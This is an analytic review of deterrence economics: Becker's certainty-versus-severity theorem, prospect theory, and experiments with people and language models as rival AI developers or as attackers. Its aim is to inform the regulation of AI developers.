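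This is the pattern Becker expected if offenders like risk and other people don't. However, prisoners are only the offenders the police caught, and prison may change how people gamble. Not every comparison fits the pattern, either, as Czech inmates were more risk-averse than students.

### A direct test of the theorem

Field studies tend to find that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and a taste for risk is only one possible reason. Offenders may be impatient, so that the last years of a long sentence hardly count, or a conviction may carry much the same stigma whatever the sentence. Engel and Nagin (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, designed an experiment that ruled out both impatience and stigma, and compared risk-averse with risk-seeking participants.

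Severity deterred the risk-averse participants more than certainty did, as Becker's theorem predicts. Certainty deterred the risk-seeking participants more than severity did, which the theorem also predicts, but only when the sanction was so severe and so frequent that offending lost money on average.

The theory predicts something similar to this result if the only choice is whether to offend, so the result is not clearly a partial failure of the theory. For example, the developers with wealth 100 who can gain 10 by a violation could face either a fine of 20 or a rarer fine of 80 with the same average.

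| Average payoff from violating | ln w, fine of 20 | ln w, fine of 80 | w², fine of 20 | w², fine of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | violates | complies | violates | violates |
| 0 | complies | complies | violates | violates |
| −1 | complies | complies | complies | violates |

The risk-seeking developer violates under either fine unless the average payoff is negative, so the two fines can lead to different behavior only when it is negative. The null results are therefore weaker evidence against the theorem than they first appear. They are stronger evidence if participants make random mistakes, because fewer participants should then violate under the fine that makes the gamble less attractive, whatever the average payoff.

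Either way, the experiment weakens the risk-seeking explanation of the field evidence. Breaking a rule is often profitable on average, as with the parking meter, and when that was true in the experiment, risk-seeking did not make more certain penalties deter better than more severe ones.

Other tests that hold the expected penalty fixed don't settle the matter. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that severity deterred more than certainty. Wieclawski (2025), a student thesis, reports mixed results that depended on whether participants saw the outcomes as gains or losses.

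In *A Random Shock Is Not Random Assignment*, Engel (2016) gave 144 participants, nearly all of them students, repeated chances to take up to 20 tokens from someone else. In one condition, the computer checked half the time, confiscated any stolen tokens it found and took one more for each one stolen. In the other, it checked 37.5% of the time and took 1.66 more for each one stolen. Stealing broke even on average in both conditions. Stealing did not differ between the conditions in the first round, and any difference over the first eight rounds was doubtful.

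Differences appeared after Engel switched each group to the other condition. Participants who moved from frequent checks to rarer, heavier penalties stole more often, which looks like an effect of certainty. Those who moved the other way did not steal significantly less often, and they took somewhat more when they stole, which seems to be an effect of severity. People were reacting to the change as well as to the penalties. A study of firms just before and after a new AI law takes effect could mislead in the same way, because the firms' first reaction may not last.

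Engel measured his participants' risk aversion with a standard series of choices between safer and riskier lotteries, but did not use the results in this paper. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the effects of certainty and severity, but not directly about Becker's explanation of the difference between them.

### When refusal is not risk aversion

Some people refuse to break a rule for profit because they think it is wrong. In *Using Experiments to Test Criminological Theory*, Nagin describes a 2025 experiment he ran with Engel and Charles Lanfear. Each participant had £6, and a "thief" could take £3 from a "target". In most conditions, other participants could pay to fine the thief.

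Participants stole less when the possible fine was large enough to make stealing unprofitable, but this threat deterred only those with low regard for others. Those with high regard mostly didn't steal even without a threat. The experimenters measured regard for others partly by how each person divided money with a stranger. It affected stealing far more than the power to punish did.

Observers can easily mistake a dislike of stealing for risk aversion. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) reports an experiment in which potential thieves could take money meant for a donation. Stealing paid on average at every combination of fine and uncertainty, so a selfish, risk-neutral person would always have stolen, but participants stole only about 55% of the time. A modeller who knew only the odds and the fines might conclude that many participants were risk-averse,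 even though they may have held back because they didn't want to take money from a charity.

An experiment on rule-breaking needs a separate measure of risk attitude, taken from gambles that harm nobody. Without that measure, the experiment shows only the effective attitude to risk in its own setting.

### Vague enforcement

Experiments mostly find that uncertainty about enforcement increases deterrence. In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004) held the expected sanction constant and found that uncertainty about either the sanction's size or its probability increased deterrence.

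Ordinary risk aversion can explain the effect of a fine of uncertain size, because such a fine is equivalent to a rarer, heavier one. The effect of an uncertain probability of being fined suggests ambiguity aversion, because that uncertainty makes no difference to someone who maximises expected utility in a single decision.

DeAngelo and Charness (2012), in *Deterrence, Expected Cost, Uncertainty and Voting*, framed participants' choice as one about speeding on a road. Participants sped less when the expected cost of speeding rose and when they did not know which enforcement regime applied. Khadjavi, in *Deterrence works for criminals*, cites the first result alongside similar findings with students.

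Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992), in *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance*, made the tax rate, the penalty or the audit probability uncertain. This raised compliance when participants got nothing in return for their taxes, but lowered it when the taxes paid for a benefit that the group shared.

Neither risk aversion nor ambiguity aversion predicts the reversal on its own. People who pay towards a common benefit may be partly relying on others to pay too, and unclear rules may make that harder to count on. Complying with many safety rules also contributes to a common benefit, since each AI developer gains from the public's trust in the whole industry. A regulator that kept such a rule vague to frighten developers could lose some of the cooperation it already had.

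Findings on the effect of voting also conflict. DeAngelo and Charness found that people were much more likely to speed under a regime they had voted for. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent* (2005) reports the opposite for contributions to a public good. A law with weak penalties did not achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when participants had voted for it. Voting for the law led them to expect that others would cooperate. A driver who wants to speed gains nothing from that expectation, and may vote for the regime that makes speeding cheapest.

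Most of these experiments also take enforcement as given, but in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty*, participants acting as judges used unreliable evidence to decide whether to punish. They were more concerned about fining someone unjustly than about letting a theft go unpunished. A heavier fine can therefore make judges less willing to impose it, which removes some of the extra deterrence. The reliability of the evidence mattered more to the potential thieves than the size of the fine.

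### Prospect theory

In the models so far, an agent's utility function fixes its attitude to risk. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, lets the same person seek risk in one gamble and avoid it in another. It has three main parts:

- **Reference point.** People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some starting point, often the status quo, and not by their final wealth. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, which tends to make them risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses.
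- **Loss aversion.** A loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good.
- **Probability weighting.** People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

In their 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people value a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25·x^0.88. They also estimated that people give a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 4%, a 10% chance 17%, a 50% chance 45% and a 90% chance 77%.

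In one experiment, 51 British prisoners and 50 other men chose between sure amounts and hypothetical lotteries. Both groups behaved roughly as the theory predicts. On average, they gambled when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and took the sure amount when gains were likely or losses were unlikely, so neither group was simply risk-averse or risk-seeking. The prisoners were more willing than the other men to gamble over losses.

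The reference point can decide whether someone complies, even when the amounts of money stay the same. The break-even violation in the running example saves 10 and brings a fine of 20 half the time. A developer whose reference point is full compliance sees the violation as an even chance of gaining or losing 10. The gain gets a weight of 0.42 and the loss gets 0.45 × 2.25 = 1.02, so this developer complies. A developer whose reference point is its position before the rule existed sees compliance as a sure loss of 10 and the violation as an even chance of losing 20. Before the multiplier for loss aversion, the sure loss feels like 7.6 and the gamble feels like 6.3, so this developer violates.

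Pogarsky and colleagues describe a test in which conference organisers told some potential participants that early registration earned a discount, and told others that late registration carried a penalty. The fees were the same for both groups. All the junior academics in the penalty group registered on time, while a third of those in the discount group were late. A regulator that describes the cost of delay as a penalty might get a similar response from individuals, but a company would probably notice that the sums were equal.

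### Why extreme penalties do not stop all crime

If Becker's argument for rare, extreme penalties is right, a government could stop nearly all crime at almost no cost. Overweighting of small probabilities makes it even harder to explain why this fails. The table keeps the average penalty at 10 and applies Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. It again leaves out loss aversion, which would multiply every figure by 2.25.

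| Probability | Penalty | How bad the threat feels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 100 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 17.3 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 27.9 |

As the probability p falls, its weight shrinks roughly in proportion to p^0.69, which is slower than p itself, while the 10/p penalty feels worse in proportion to (10/p)^0.88. Their product, the threat as a whole, therefore grows like p^(−0.19), without limit. This fits Dhami and al-Nowaihi's finding that Becker's result survives under prospect theory.

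The effect of making a penalty rarer but heavier can differ between people. For the British prisoners, the exponents were about 0.54 for probability weight and 0.60 for losses. At small probabilities, making a penalty ten times rarer and ten times heavier would strengthen the threat by only about 13%. The other men's exponents, 0.55 and 0.83, imply an increase of about 90%. These estimates come from imaginary stakes of at most a few hundred pounds, so they are weak evidence about how people would respond to a prison sentence.

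Prospect theory can explain why people still offend only if some of them ignore a small chance of punishment instead of overweighting it. Kahneman and Tversky noted in 1979 that people may treat very unlikely events this way. No penalty deters someone who treats a 0.1% chance as zero. If a population contains both kinds of people, raising the penalty and cutting the probability will increase deterrence for those who overweight the small chance and remove it for those who ignore it.

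The flattening of losses also helps to explain why longer sentences may add little deterrence. Pogarsky and colleagues cite a study of tax compliance in which any chance of criminal prosecution had a strong effect, but raising that chance further had no detectable effect. They also cite evidence from Maryland that offenders reoffended more when their sentence was further below the one they had been threatened with, possibly because a four-year sentence feels like a gain to someone who expected eight.

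### Why people pay tax when audits are rare

Expected utility theory predicts far more tax evasion than people commit, and Dhami and al-Nowaihi say that prospect theory explains the evidence easily. At the American audit rate of 1.7%, a risk-neutral taxpayer would hide income unless the penalty was about 58 times the tax evaded. Prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, does lower this threshold to about nine times if the taxpayer measures gains and losses from income after paying the full tax. The threshold falls because the taxpayer gives the audit a weight of 5.6% instead of 1.7%, and because loss aversion makes the penalty count for more than an equal gain.

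Yet the ordinary American penalty was only 20% of the underpayment, and at that rate the benefit of evading still outweighs the threat by nearly thirty to one. So overweighting and loss aversion alone can't explain honest tax returns. Honest taxpayers must also fear something worse than the ordinary penalty, believe that detection is more likely than the audit rate implies, or prefer to be honest.

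Prospect theory does better at explaining how tax withholding affects compliance. Pogarsky and colleagues cite evidence that people underpay less when the authorities have withheld more of the year's tax in advance. Under expected utility, the amount withheld shouldn't matter, because the final bill is the same.

Suppose a taxpayer can hide some income, with an even chance of saving $100 or losing $100. Someone due a $200 refund who hides income will end up with $300 or $100. People tend to avoid risk when they see a gain, so this taxpayer files honestly. Someone who still owes $200 will end up paying $100 or $300, and the prospect of a loss makes the gamble more attractive. A risk-neutral taxpayer would be indifferent in both cases.

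People with more tax withheld often have less income they could hide, which weakens the evidence on withholding. A cleaner test would vary the amount withheld at random while giving everyone the same opportunities to cheat.

### The trouble with reference points

Critics object that prospect theory can fit almost anything because the reference point is a free choice. This problem is serious in Block and Gerety's cartel experiment, where a cartel facing a 25% chance of a $5 penalty gained $2.50 three times in four and otherwise lost $2.50. If the sellers measured gains and losses from their current earnings, the gain would get a weight of 0.57 and the loss 0.29 × 2.25 = 0.66, where 2.25 is the factor for loss aversion. The theory would then predict that they refuse to collude, but they colluded in 97% of those rounds.

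If the sellers had come to expect $2.50 a round because they had practised colluding in earlier sessions, competing would feel like a loss of $2.50. With only that change, the same estimates predict that cartels will refuse the break-even gamble with a $25 penalty, be almost indifferent to the one with a $10 penalty and accept the one with a $5 penalty. The groups colluded in 10%, 54% and 70% of those rounds, respectively.

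The fit is close, but the reference point was chosen after the results were known. The same three figures also fit if the students were slightly risk-averse and enjoyed colluding a little, so the experiment can't show whether they had a fixed attitude to risk.

Defenders of prospect theory can reply that some of its conclusions don't depend on the choice of reference point. Dhami and al-Nowaihi prove their version of Becker's result for fixed reference points and then for a wider range, and they also allow offenders to differ. Where the choice does matter, a researcher can state the reference point in advance or manipulate it, as the conference organisers did. In the cartel experiment, the explanation based on expectations implies that sellers who had never practised colluding would accept fewer of the break-even gambles, which is easy to check.

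The objection still applies to models of AI developers. A developer's reference point might be last year's profit, the launch date it promised to investors or a rival's valuation. A modeller who picks whichever one fits the developer's past behaviour has explained very little, and needs to test that reference point on another of the developer's decisions.

### From students to firms

Block and Gerety argued that if students are cautious over a few dollars, managers will be at least as cautious when the sums are large. That is plausible when managers risk their own money, but it leaves out diversified shareholders and limited liability, which can make a firm less cautious than its managers.

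Small stakes also make a null result hard to interpret. In Engel's experiment, a participant could steal at most 60 euro cents in a round. For someone with logarithmic utility and wealth of €15, roughly what participants earned, the risk premiums in the two conditions would differ by less than one cent. An experiment can easily miss an effect that small, and missing it would not show how a company responds to a fine of 7% of its revenue.

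Experimenters also cannot impose the penalties for which attitude to risk should matter most, such as prison or the loss of a whole business. Participants in these experiments had a kind of limited liability. Engel's could lose only their earnings and a small attendance fee, and Block and Gerety would have paid nothing to a student who finished below zero, without asking the student to pay the difference.

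Low stakes can also bias results towards rule-breaking. In his survey *Experimental Criminal Law* (2016), Engel warns that a corruption experiment may overstate how often people take bribes, because so little is at risk or because participants think the experimenter wants them to. Neither reason applies to a company with a legal department, although it may have other reasons to break rules, such as a bonus that depends on launching early.

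Finally, most participants decided alone. *How to Punish a Corporation* notes that the best research on deterrence concerns individuals who commit street crime and violence. Block and Gerety's cartels were more like firms, because three to five people talked before each decision and shared the penalty. But the hundreds of rounds came from the same six groups, so they provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent rounds would.

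## Experiments in which people and language models play developers or attackers

Most experiments so far have studied theft, cheating or price fixing, and few participants had a competitor who could get ahead by breaking the rules. Two studies from 2026, one with people and one with language models, add such a competitor. In an older series of experiments, people play attackers and choose a target.

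### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a version of Han's race model. In each round, both participants simultaneously choose safe or unsafe work. Safe work moves a company forward 1 step and unsafe work 1.5 steps. Unsafe work also earns more in the round itself. Two safe companies earn 1 unit each and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so races average nine rounds.

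The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tie split the prize. A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that destroys everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the experimental condition. A company that finishes behind has no risk of a setback.

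Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin flips, a standard measure of risk attitude devised by the economists Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman.

| Gamble | Lower payoff | Higher payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 44 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 52 | 34 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 36 |
| 6 | 2 | 70 | 36 |

A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the last two gambles, a risk-seeking person chooses the sixth, and the more risk-averse people are, the earlier the gamble they choose. The third gamble was the most popular.

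Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that participants would work safely more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that risk attitude would predict unsafe choices, especially at 90%. Neither prediction held. Participants worked unsafely about 56% of the time in both conditions. In the main regressions, which cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, each step towards a riskier gamble changed the log-odds of an unsafe choice by only −0.01 to −0.03, with a standard error of about 0.03, so if anything, people who liked riskier gambles worked slightly more safely.

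The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing the first results. Unsafe work was more common there, at 64%, and the difference was just significant in a simple comparison. But 69% of the participants in that condition were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition, and the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex.

### How much the null result shows

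The experiment was large enough to detect a strong effect of risk attitude. Judging by the standard error, people who chose the riskiest gamble plausibly worked unsafely between 9 percentage points less often and 6 points more often than those who chose the safest. The test of whether risk attitude matters more at 90% is much weaker, because its standard error is more than twice as large.

A single choice of gamble is a noisy measure of risk preference, and noise can hide a real relationship. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015 between participants' gambles and their rates of unsafe work. With 341 participants, sampling error gives a range of about −0.12 to 0.09. Even if half of the variation in gamble choices were noise, a true correlation above 0.13 would be unlikely. So noise could be hiding a weak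 relationship but probably not a strong one.

The low stakes are a bigger problem. The best possible outcome of any gamble was worth £1.40. A participant with logarithmic utility and more than 56p of other money should choose the fifth gamble, and everyone who finished received £2 for taking part. Diminishing marginal utility of wealth therefore can't explain why most of those who chose the third gamble did so, which is Rabin's point about small bets again. The task measured some other dislike of small risks, so its results are little help in predicting how a founder who could lose the whole company would behave.

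The rules of the race also make risk attitude hard to see. The table compares three plans for a nine-round race in which the rival always works unsafely.

| Plan | Possible earnings | Average at 60% maximum risk | Average at 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Safe once, then unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Always unsafe | 68, or 0 after a setback | 27.2 | 6.8 |

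At 60%, a risk-neutral participant should always work unsafely. A risk-averse participant who has utility √x and counts only the money from the race should work safely in the first round, which leaves the company half a step behind, and unsafely after that, because a company that loses can't suffer a setback. The two participants' choices differ only in the first round, which the main regressions leave out. Risk attitudes could therefore shape people's plans but have almost no effect on the measured outcome.

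Pham and colleagues found a hint of this in their reanalysis. They grouped participants by their pattern of play over the first five rounds, and the groups differed in the gambles they had chosen. The finding came from an exploratory search, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

The null result is fairly good evidence that people's taste for small gambles doesn't predict how often they work unsafely in this game. Risk attitude could still matter among real developers, since the participants were 28 years old on average and most had probably never run a company.

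### Rivals and race position

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other explanations of unsafe work. The best predictor was the rival's previous move. In a regression without interaction terms, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one (coefficient 0.86).

The size of this effect depends on the regression. In the fullest version, the coefficient is 0.61 for a participant who worked safely in the previous round and was at an average position in the race, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and is no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.057). The higher figure may partly reflect pairs in which both people liked unsafe work. But if participants copy each other, that also creates lasting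 differences between pairs, so the lower figure may be an underestimate.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The sum of the coefficients in the most complete regression is the change in the log-odds of an unsafe choice for each step a company is ahead.

| Own previous move | Rival's previous move | Change per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.30 |
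| Safe | Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.17 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.21 |

Being behind is associated with more unsafe work only among participants who worked safely in the previous round, and the association is clear only when the rival also worked safely. Even then it is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the participant's first-round choice. The evidence that the association reverses among participants who worked unsafely in the previous round is somewhat stronger (p = 0.011 for the interaction). Since unsafe work moves a company forward faster, people inclined to it tend to end up ahead, which makes the effect of position difficult to isolate. The researchers warn that none of these results establishes cause and effect.

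Still, copying a rival makes sense whatever a company's attitude to risk, because a company that stays safe after its rival's unsafe move falls behind and earns less in each round. In that respect, the experiment supports the race models, in which the payoffs can make agents look risk-seeking.

The experiment's results do not match the predicted amounts of unsafe work. In a model where participants imitate whichever strategy earns more on average, the predicted rate of unsafe work is 99% at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, according to a reconstruction by Pham and colleagues. The actual rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. The model comes close to these rates only if people respond weakly to differences in earnings and often pick a strategy at random.

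### Language models as developers

Pham and colleagues also ran the race with language models playing both companies. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Over the first five rounds, the average rate of unsafe work ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for one of the Gemini models, compared with 56% for people.

Each model's play varied much less than the human participants' did. An algorithm sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Claude Opus 5 worked unsafely in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high. The average across several such models could match the human average even if the models didn't play like any group of people.

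The researchers varied risk attitude by describing the company's executive in the prompt, using six personas adapted from the six gambles. They tested this on five of the seven models. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe work by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The two studies measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show that risk attitude matters far more to language models than to people. The human participants revealed an attitude they already had, while the models followed an instruction to adopt one. If a researcher uses personas to test whether risk-averse developers are safer, the prompt largely determines the result.

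A model's choices also can't show its attitude to risk unless it understands the gamble. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that is not one of the seven.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Working out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstructing the state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
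| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

A model that gets the expected payoff wrong five times in six can't usefully be called risk-neutral, risk-averse or risk-seeking. The larger models in the races may well calculate better, but their choices aren't evidence of that, because Qwen could repeat the rules almost perfectly and still lose track of the game.

Small changes in presentation also affected play. When the researchers added a card showing the correct payoffs and risks for each choice, unsafe work rose from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In another test, the story around the game changed the models' choices when the letter P stood for safe work, but not when Q did.

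Personas can complicate the evidence on how race position affects unsafe work. In races with three to five models, GPT-5-nano without a persona worked unsafely 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which looks like a fear of falling behind. With the boldest personas, the rates were 50% when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably arises because companies that often work unsafely take the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

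These simulations are useful for trying out an experiment before paying people to take part, and for studying AI agents that will make business decisions themselves. They are weak evidence about human developers because the models had no money, job or company to lose.

### People as attackers

Someone who attacks a target that a risk-neutral attacker would avoid may like or dislike risk, or may have made a mistake. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) compares models that emphasise one explanation or the other. It extends work the same researchers first published in 2011.

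Their online game was modeled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Participants saw eight gates, three of them guarded, and chose one to open. The screen showed the probability of a guard at each gate, the reward if it was unguarded and the penalty if it was guarded. Participants received 50 cents plus a cent for each point they won. The researchers tested ten protection plans on each of seven sets of payoffs, and at least 80 people played each combination.

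Each plan was the defender's best response to a particular model of the attacker. In the quantal response model, the attacker usually picks a good target but sometimes makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If Uᵢ is the average payoff from attacking target i, the attacker chooses it with probability

e^(λUᵢ) / (the sum of e^(λUⱼ) over all targets j)

The number λ measures how accurately the attacker chooses the best target. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows it almost always chooses the best target. An earlier round of games gave an estimate of λ = 0.55. With that value, a risk-neutral attacker choosing between two targets picks the one with the higher average payoff 63% of the time if the difference is one point, and 90% of the time if it is four points.

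The rival plans assumed attackers who value gambles by their average payoff or by prospect theory. Some plans assumed that the attacker always chooses the best target by that measure, while others assumed that he might choose any target that is nearly as good. The table counts how many of the seven sets of payoffs had a quantal response plan with λ = 0.55 protecting the gates significantly better (at the 10% level).

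| Assumption behind the rival plan | Quantal response better |
|---|---|
| Best average payoff, no mistakes | 6 |
| Near-best average payoff | 5 |
| Best by prospect theory, no mistakes | 7 |
| Near-best by prospect theory | 4 |
| Attacker does the most damage possible | 7 |

None of the alternatives did significantly better than quantal response in any set. Allowing for mistakes improved the defender's results under both ways of valuing gambles, but replacing average payoffs with prospect theory did not consistently help. The prospect theory plans in the table use Tversky and Kahneman's published estimates. When the researchers instead fitted the theory to earlier players of the same game, the last two prospect theory counts became 6 and 7, so the better of the two plans got worse.

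Attackers' mistakes matter to a defender because they lead people to attack targets that would be ruled out if attackers chose precisely. In one set of payoffs, a gate offered attackers a reward of 1 against a penalty of 10. Two of the defence plans that assumed attackers would make only near-best choices left this gate almost unguarded, yet about a tenth of participants attacked it, and the defender usually lost 6 points when they did.

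Prospect theory was no better at predicting individual choices. In new games, 33% of participants chose the gate with the highest average payoff, and 29% chose the gate that prospect theory predicted. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so both predictions beat chance, but each was wrong for most participants.

Observers can easily mistake errors for attitudes to risk. With λ = 0.55, a risk-neutral person would choose 37% of the time to accept a gamble with an expected loss of one point rather than do nothing. An observer who saw only those choices could call the person risk-seeking.

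### Separating risk attitude from error

The comparison doesn't settle how much of the behaviour was error. Yang and colleagues never combined prospect theory with the quantal response formula, so quantal response may have performed better because it modelled mistakes better, even if its assumption of a risk-neutral attacker was wrong. Some of their results suggest that attackers did not simply compare average payoffs. Participants were drawn to the gate with the fewest guards, as if its average payoff were 1.3 points higher than it was. In a further experiment with four sets of payoffs, a plan that allowed for this preference did significantly better in the two sets where losing that gate carried a large penalty, and about equally well in the other two.

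*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, presents a method called MATCH. When an attacker departs from its best choice, MATCH limits how much the defender can lose, in proportion to how much the attacker loses by doing so. It does this without modelling the attacker's decisions. MATCH outperformed plain quantal response in tests on over 100 sets of payoffs.

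Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, then kept the quantal response formula but replaced the average payoff with a weighted sum:

−9.85 × probability of a guard + 0.37 × reward − 0.15 × penalty

The researchers estimated the weights from the choices of 33 people. On 100 other sets of payoffs, the new model's predictions fitted the observed choices in 51%, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. Across 22 sets, the new plan protected significantly better than MATCH in 13 and worse in 1. When the researchers gave MATCH the same weights and tuned its safety margin, the new plan did better in 5 and worse in 3. Much of the improvement therefore came from a better description of what attackers care about, which a robust method like MATCH can also use.

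The estimated weights allow a rough test of participants' attitude to risk. Suppose a gate has a reward and a penalty of 5 points each and is guarded three-eighths of the time, the average for three guards and eight gates. To offset a 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of a guard, a risk-neutral attacker would need 1.9 points more reward or 2.1 points less penalty. The estimated weights imply 2.7 points more reward or 6.6 points less penalty, which exceeds the whole penalty. Participants cared more about the chance of being caught, relative to both the reward and the penalty, than a risk-neutral attacker would.

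The attackers' weak response to the size of the prize suggests risk aversion, while their weak response to the size of the penalty suggests risk-seeking. No utility function that is concave throughout, or convex throughout, gives both results. Prospect theory can explain both, because its value function flattens for large gains and large losses. A rule of thumb such as "avoid the guards" would also produce both, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may rely on such simple rules. In either case, a defender who wants to deter these attackers should put more effort into catching them than into raising the penalty.

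Nguyen and colleagues also recruited security experts who serve or have served in an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps, and found them more rational than the online workers, who played for cents. The plan with the estimated weights still protected better against the experts than a plan that assumed no mistakes, but its advantage over MATCH was smaller than it was against the online workers. A thief who spends months preparing to steal an AI model's weights probably resembles the experts more than the online workers.

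Participants in these games always had to open a gate, so their choices don't show what would persuade an attacker to stay at home.

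## Records of offenders, firms and attackers

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't set the odds and penalties that offenders face, and they seldom know what offenders believed about either. They have to infer attitudes to risk from the crimes people commit, or from how crime changes when police and courts act differently.

### Certainty and severity in the field

Most field studies find that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of economic research, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) report considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Durlauf and Nagin reach a similar conclusion and attribute the effect of police to the threat of arrest.

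Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, cite work by David Lee and Justin McCrary in which crime sometimes responded ten times as strongly to the likelihood of arrest as to the expected sentence. They also cite Grogger (1991), in *Certainty vs. Severity of Punishment*, as evidence that certainty deters crime more than severity does. Grogger used the criminal and employment histories of young male arrestees to estimate deterrence separately from incapacitation, the fall in crime because offenders are locked up. His sample excludes anyone whom the threat of punishment kept from ever being arrested, so it may not show how the most cautious people respond.

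If offenders maximise expected utility and keep their gains even when caught, Becker's theorem implies that those who respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity are risk-seeking. Many scholars find this disturbing because it would make criminals different from everyone else. But there are reasons to doubt both the evidence and the inference.

Mungan and Klick point out that large changes in punishment are rarer than large changes in police numbers, so studies of severity have less variation to analyze. The weak evidence that severity deters is therefore not strong evidence that it has no effect.

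A mass release of Italian prisoners provided one such change. Those who reoffended had to serve the rest of their old sentence as well as the new one, so two people with the same original sentence could face different threats depending on when they had entered prison. According to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, the economists Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found that each extra month of suspended sentence cut the chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points. A 10% longer threatened sentence led to 7.4% fewer convictions, which is a strong response to severity. However, the prisoners with longer suspended sentences had also spent less time in prison, which may be why they reoffended less.

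Crime statistics can also exaggerate the effect of certainty. Researchers often measure certainty as arrests divided by recorded crimes. Suppose victims report 10% more crimes, while actual crime and arrests stay the same. Recorded crime rises by 10% and the measured chance of arrest falls by 9%, so weaker enforcement appears to have caused more crime. Average sentence length doesn't have this built-in link because it isn't calculated from recorded crime.

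*Certainty, severity, and their relative deterrent effects* adds that totals for a whole city or country can't show individual attitudes to risk. It also traces the emphasis on certainty to the reformers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, who were reacting to eighteenth-century courts that imposed cruel penalties haphazardly. Their emphasis may have suited those courts without reflecting a general fact about offenders.

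### Why risk-averse offenders may respond more to certainty

Even if the field estimates are right, they don't show that offenders like risk. In Becker's model, an offender keeps the gain from a crime after being caught. Mungan and Klick let the authorities take back a share a of the gain b. If p is the chance of being caught and s is the fine, the average payoff from the crime is

b − pab − ps

A higher certainty, p, increases both subtracted amounts, while a higher severity, s, increases only the last one. This additional effect of certainty can more than offset the extra weight that a risk-averse offender gives to severity.

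For example, suppose a thief with wealth 100 can steal goods worth 10 and has a 30% chance of being caught and fined 20. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent of stealing falls if the chance rises by a tenth, to 33%, or if the fine rises by a tenth, to 22.

| Thief | Fall when certainty rises by 10% | Fall when severity rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ln w (risk-averse), keeps the goods | 0.62 | 0.70 |
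| ln w (risk-averse), loses the goods if caught | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| w² (risk-seeking), keeps the goods | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The risk-averse thief who loses the goods when caught responds more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. The difference is larger than for the risk-seeking thief who keeps the goods. Losing about a quarter of the goods' value would be enough to make certainty matter more to the risk-averse thief.

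This rebuttal works only if the measure of severity leaves out the lost goods. Mungan and Klick think scholars usually count only the legal penalty, so their objection applies to most of the literature.

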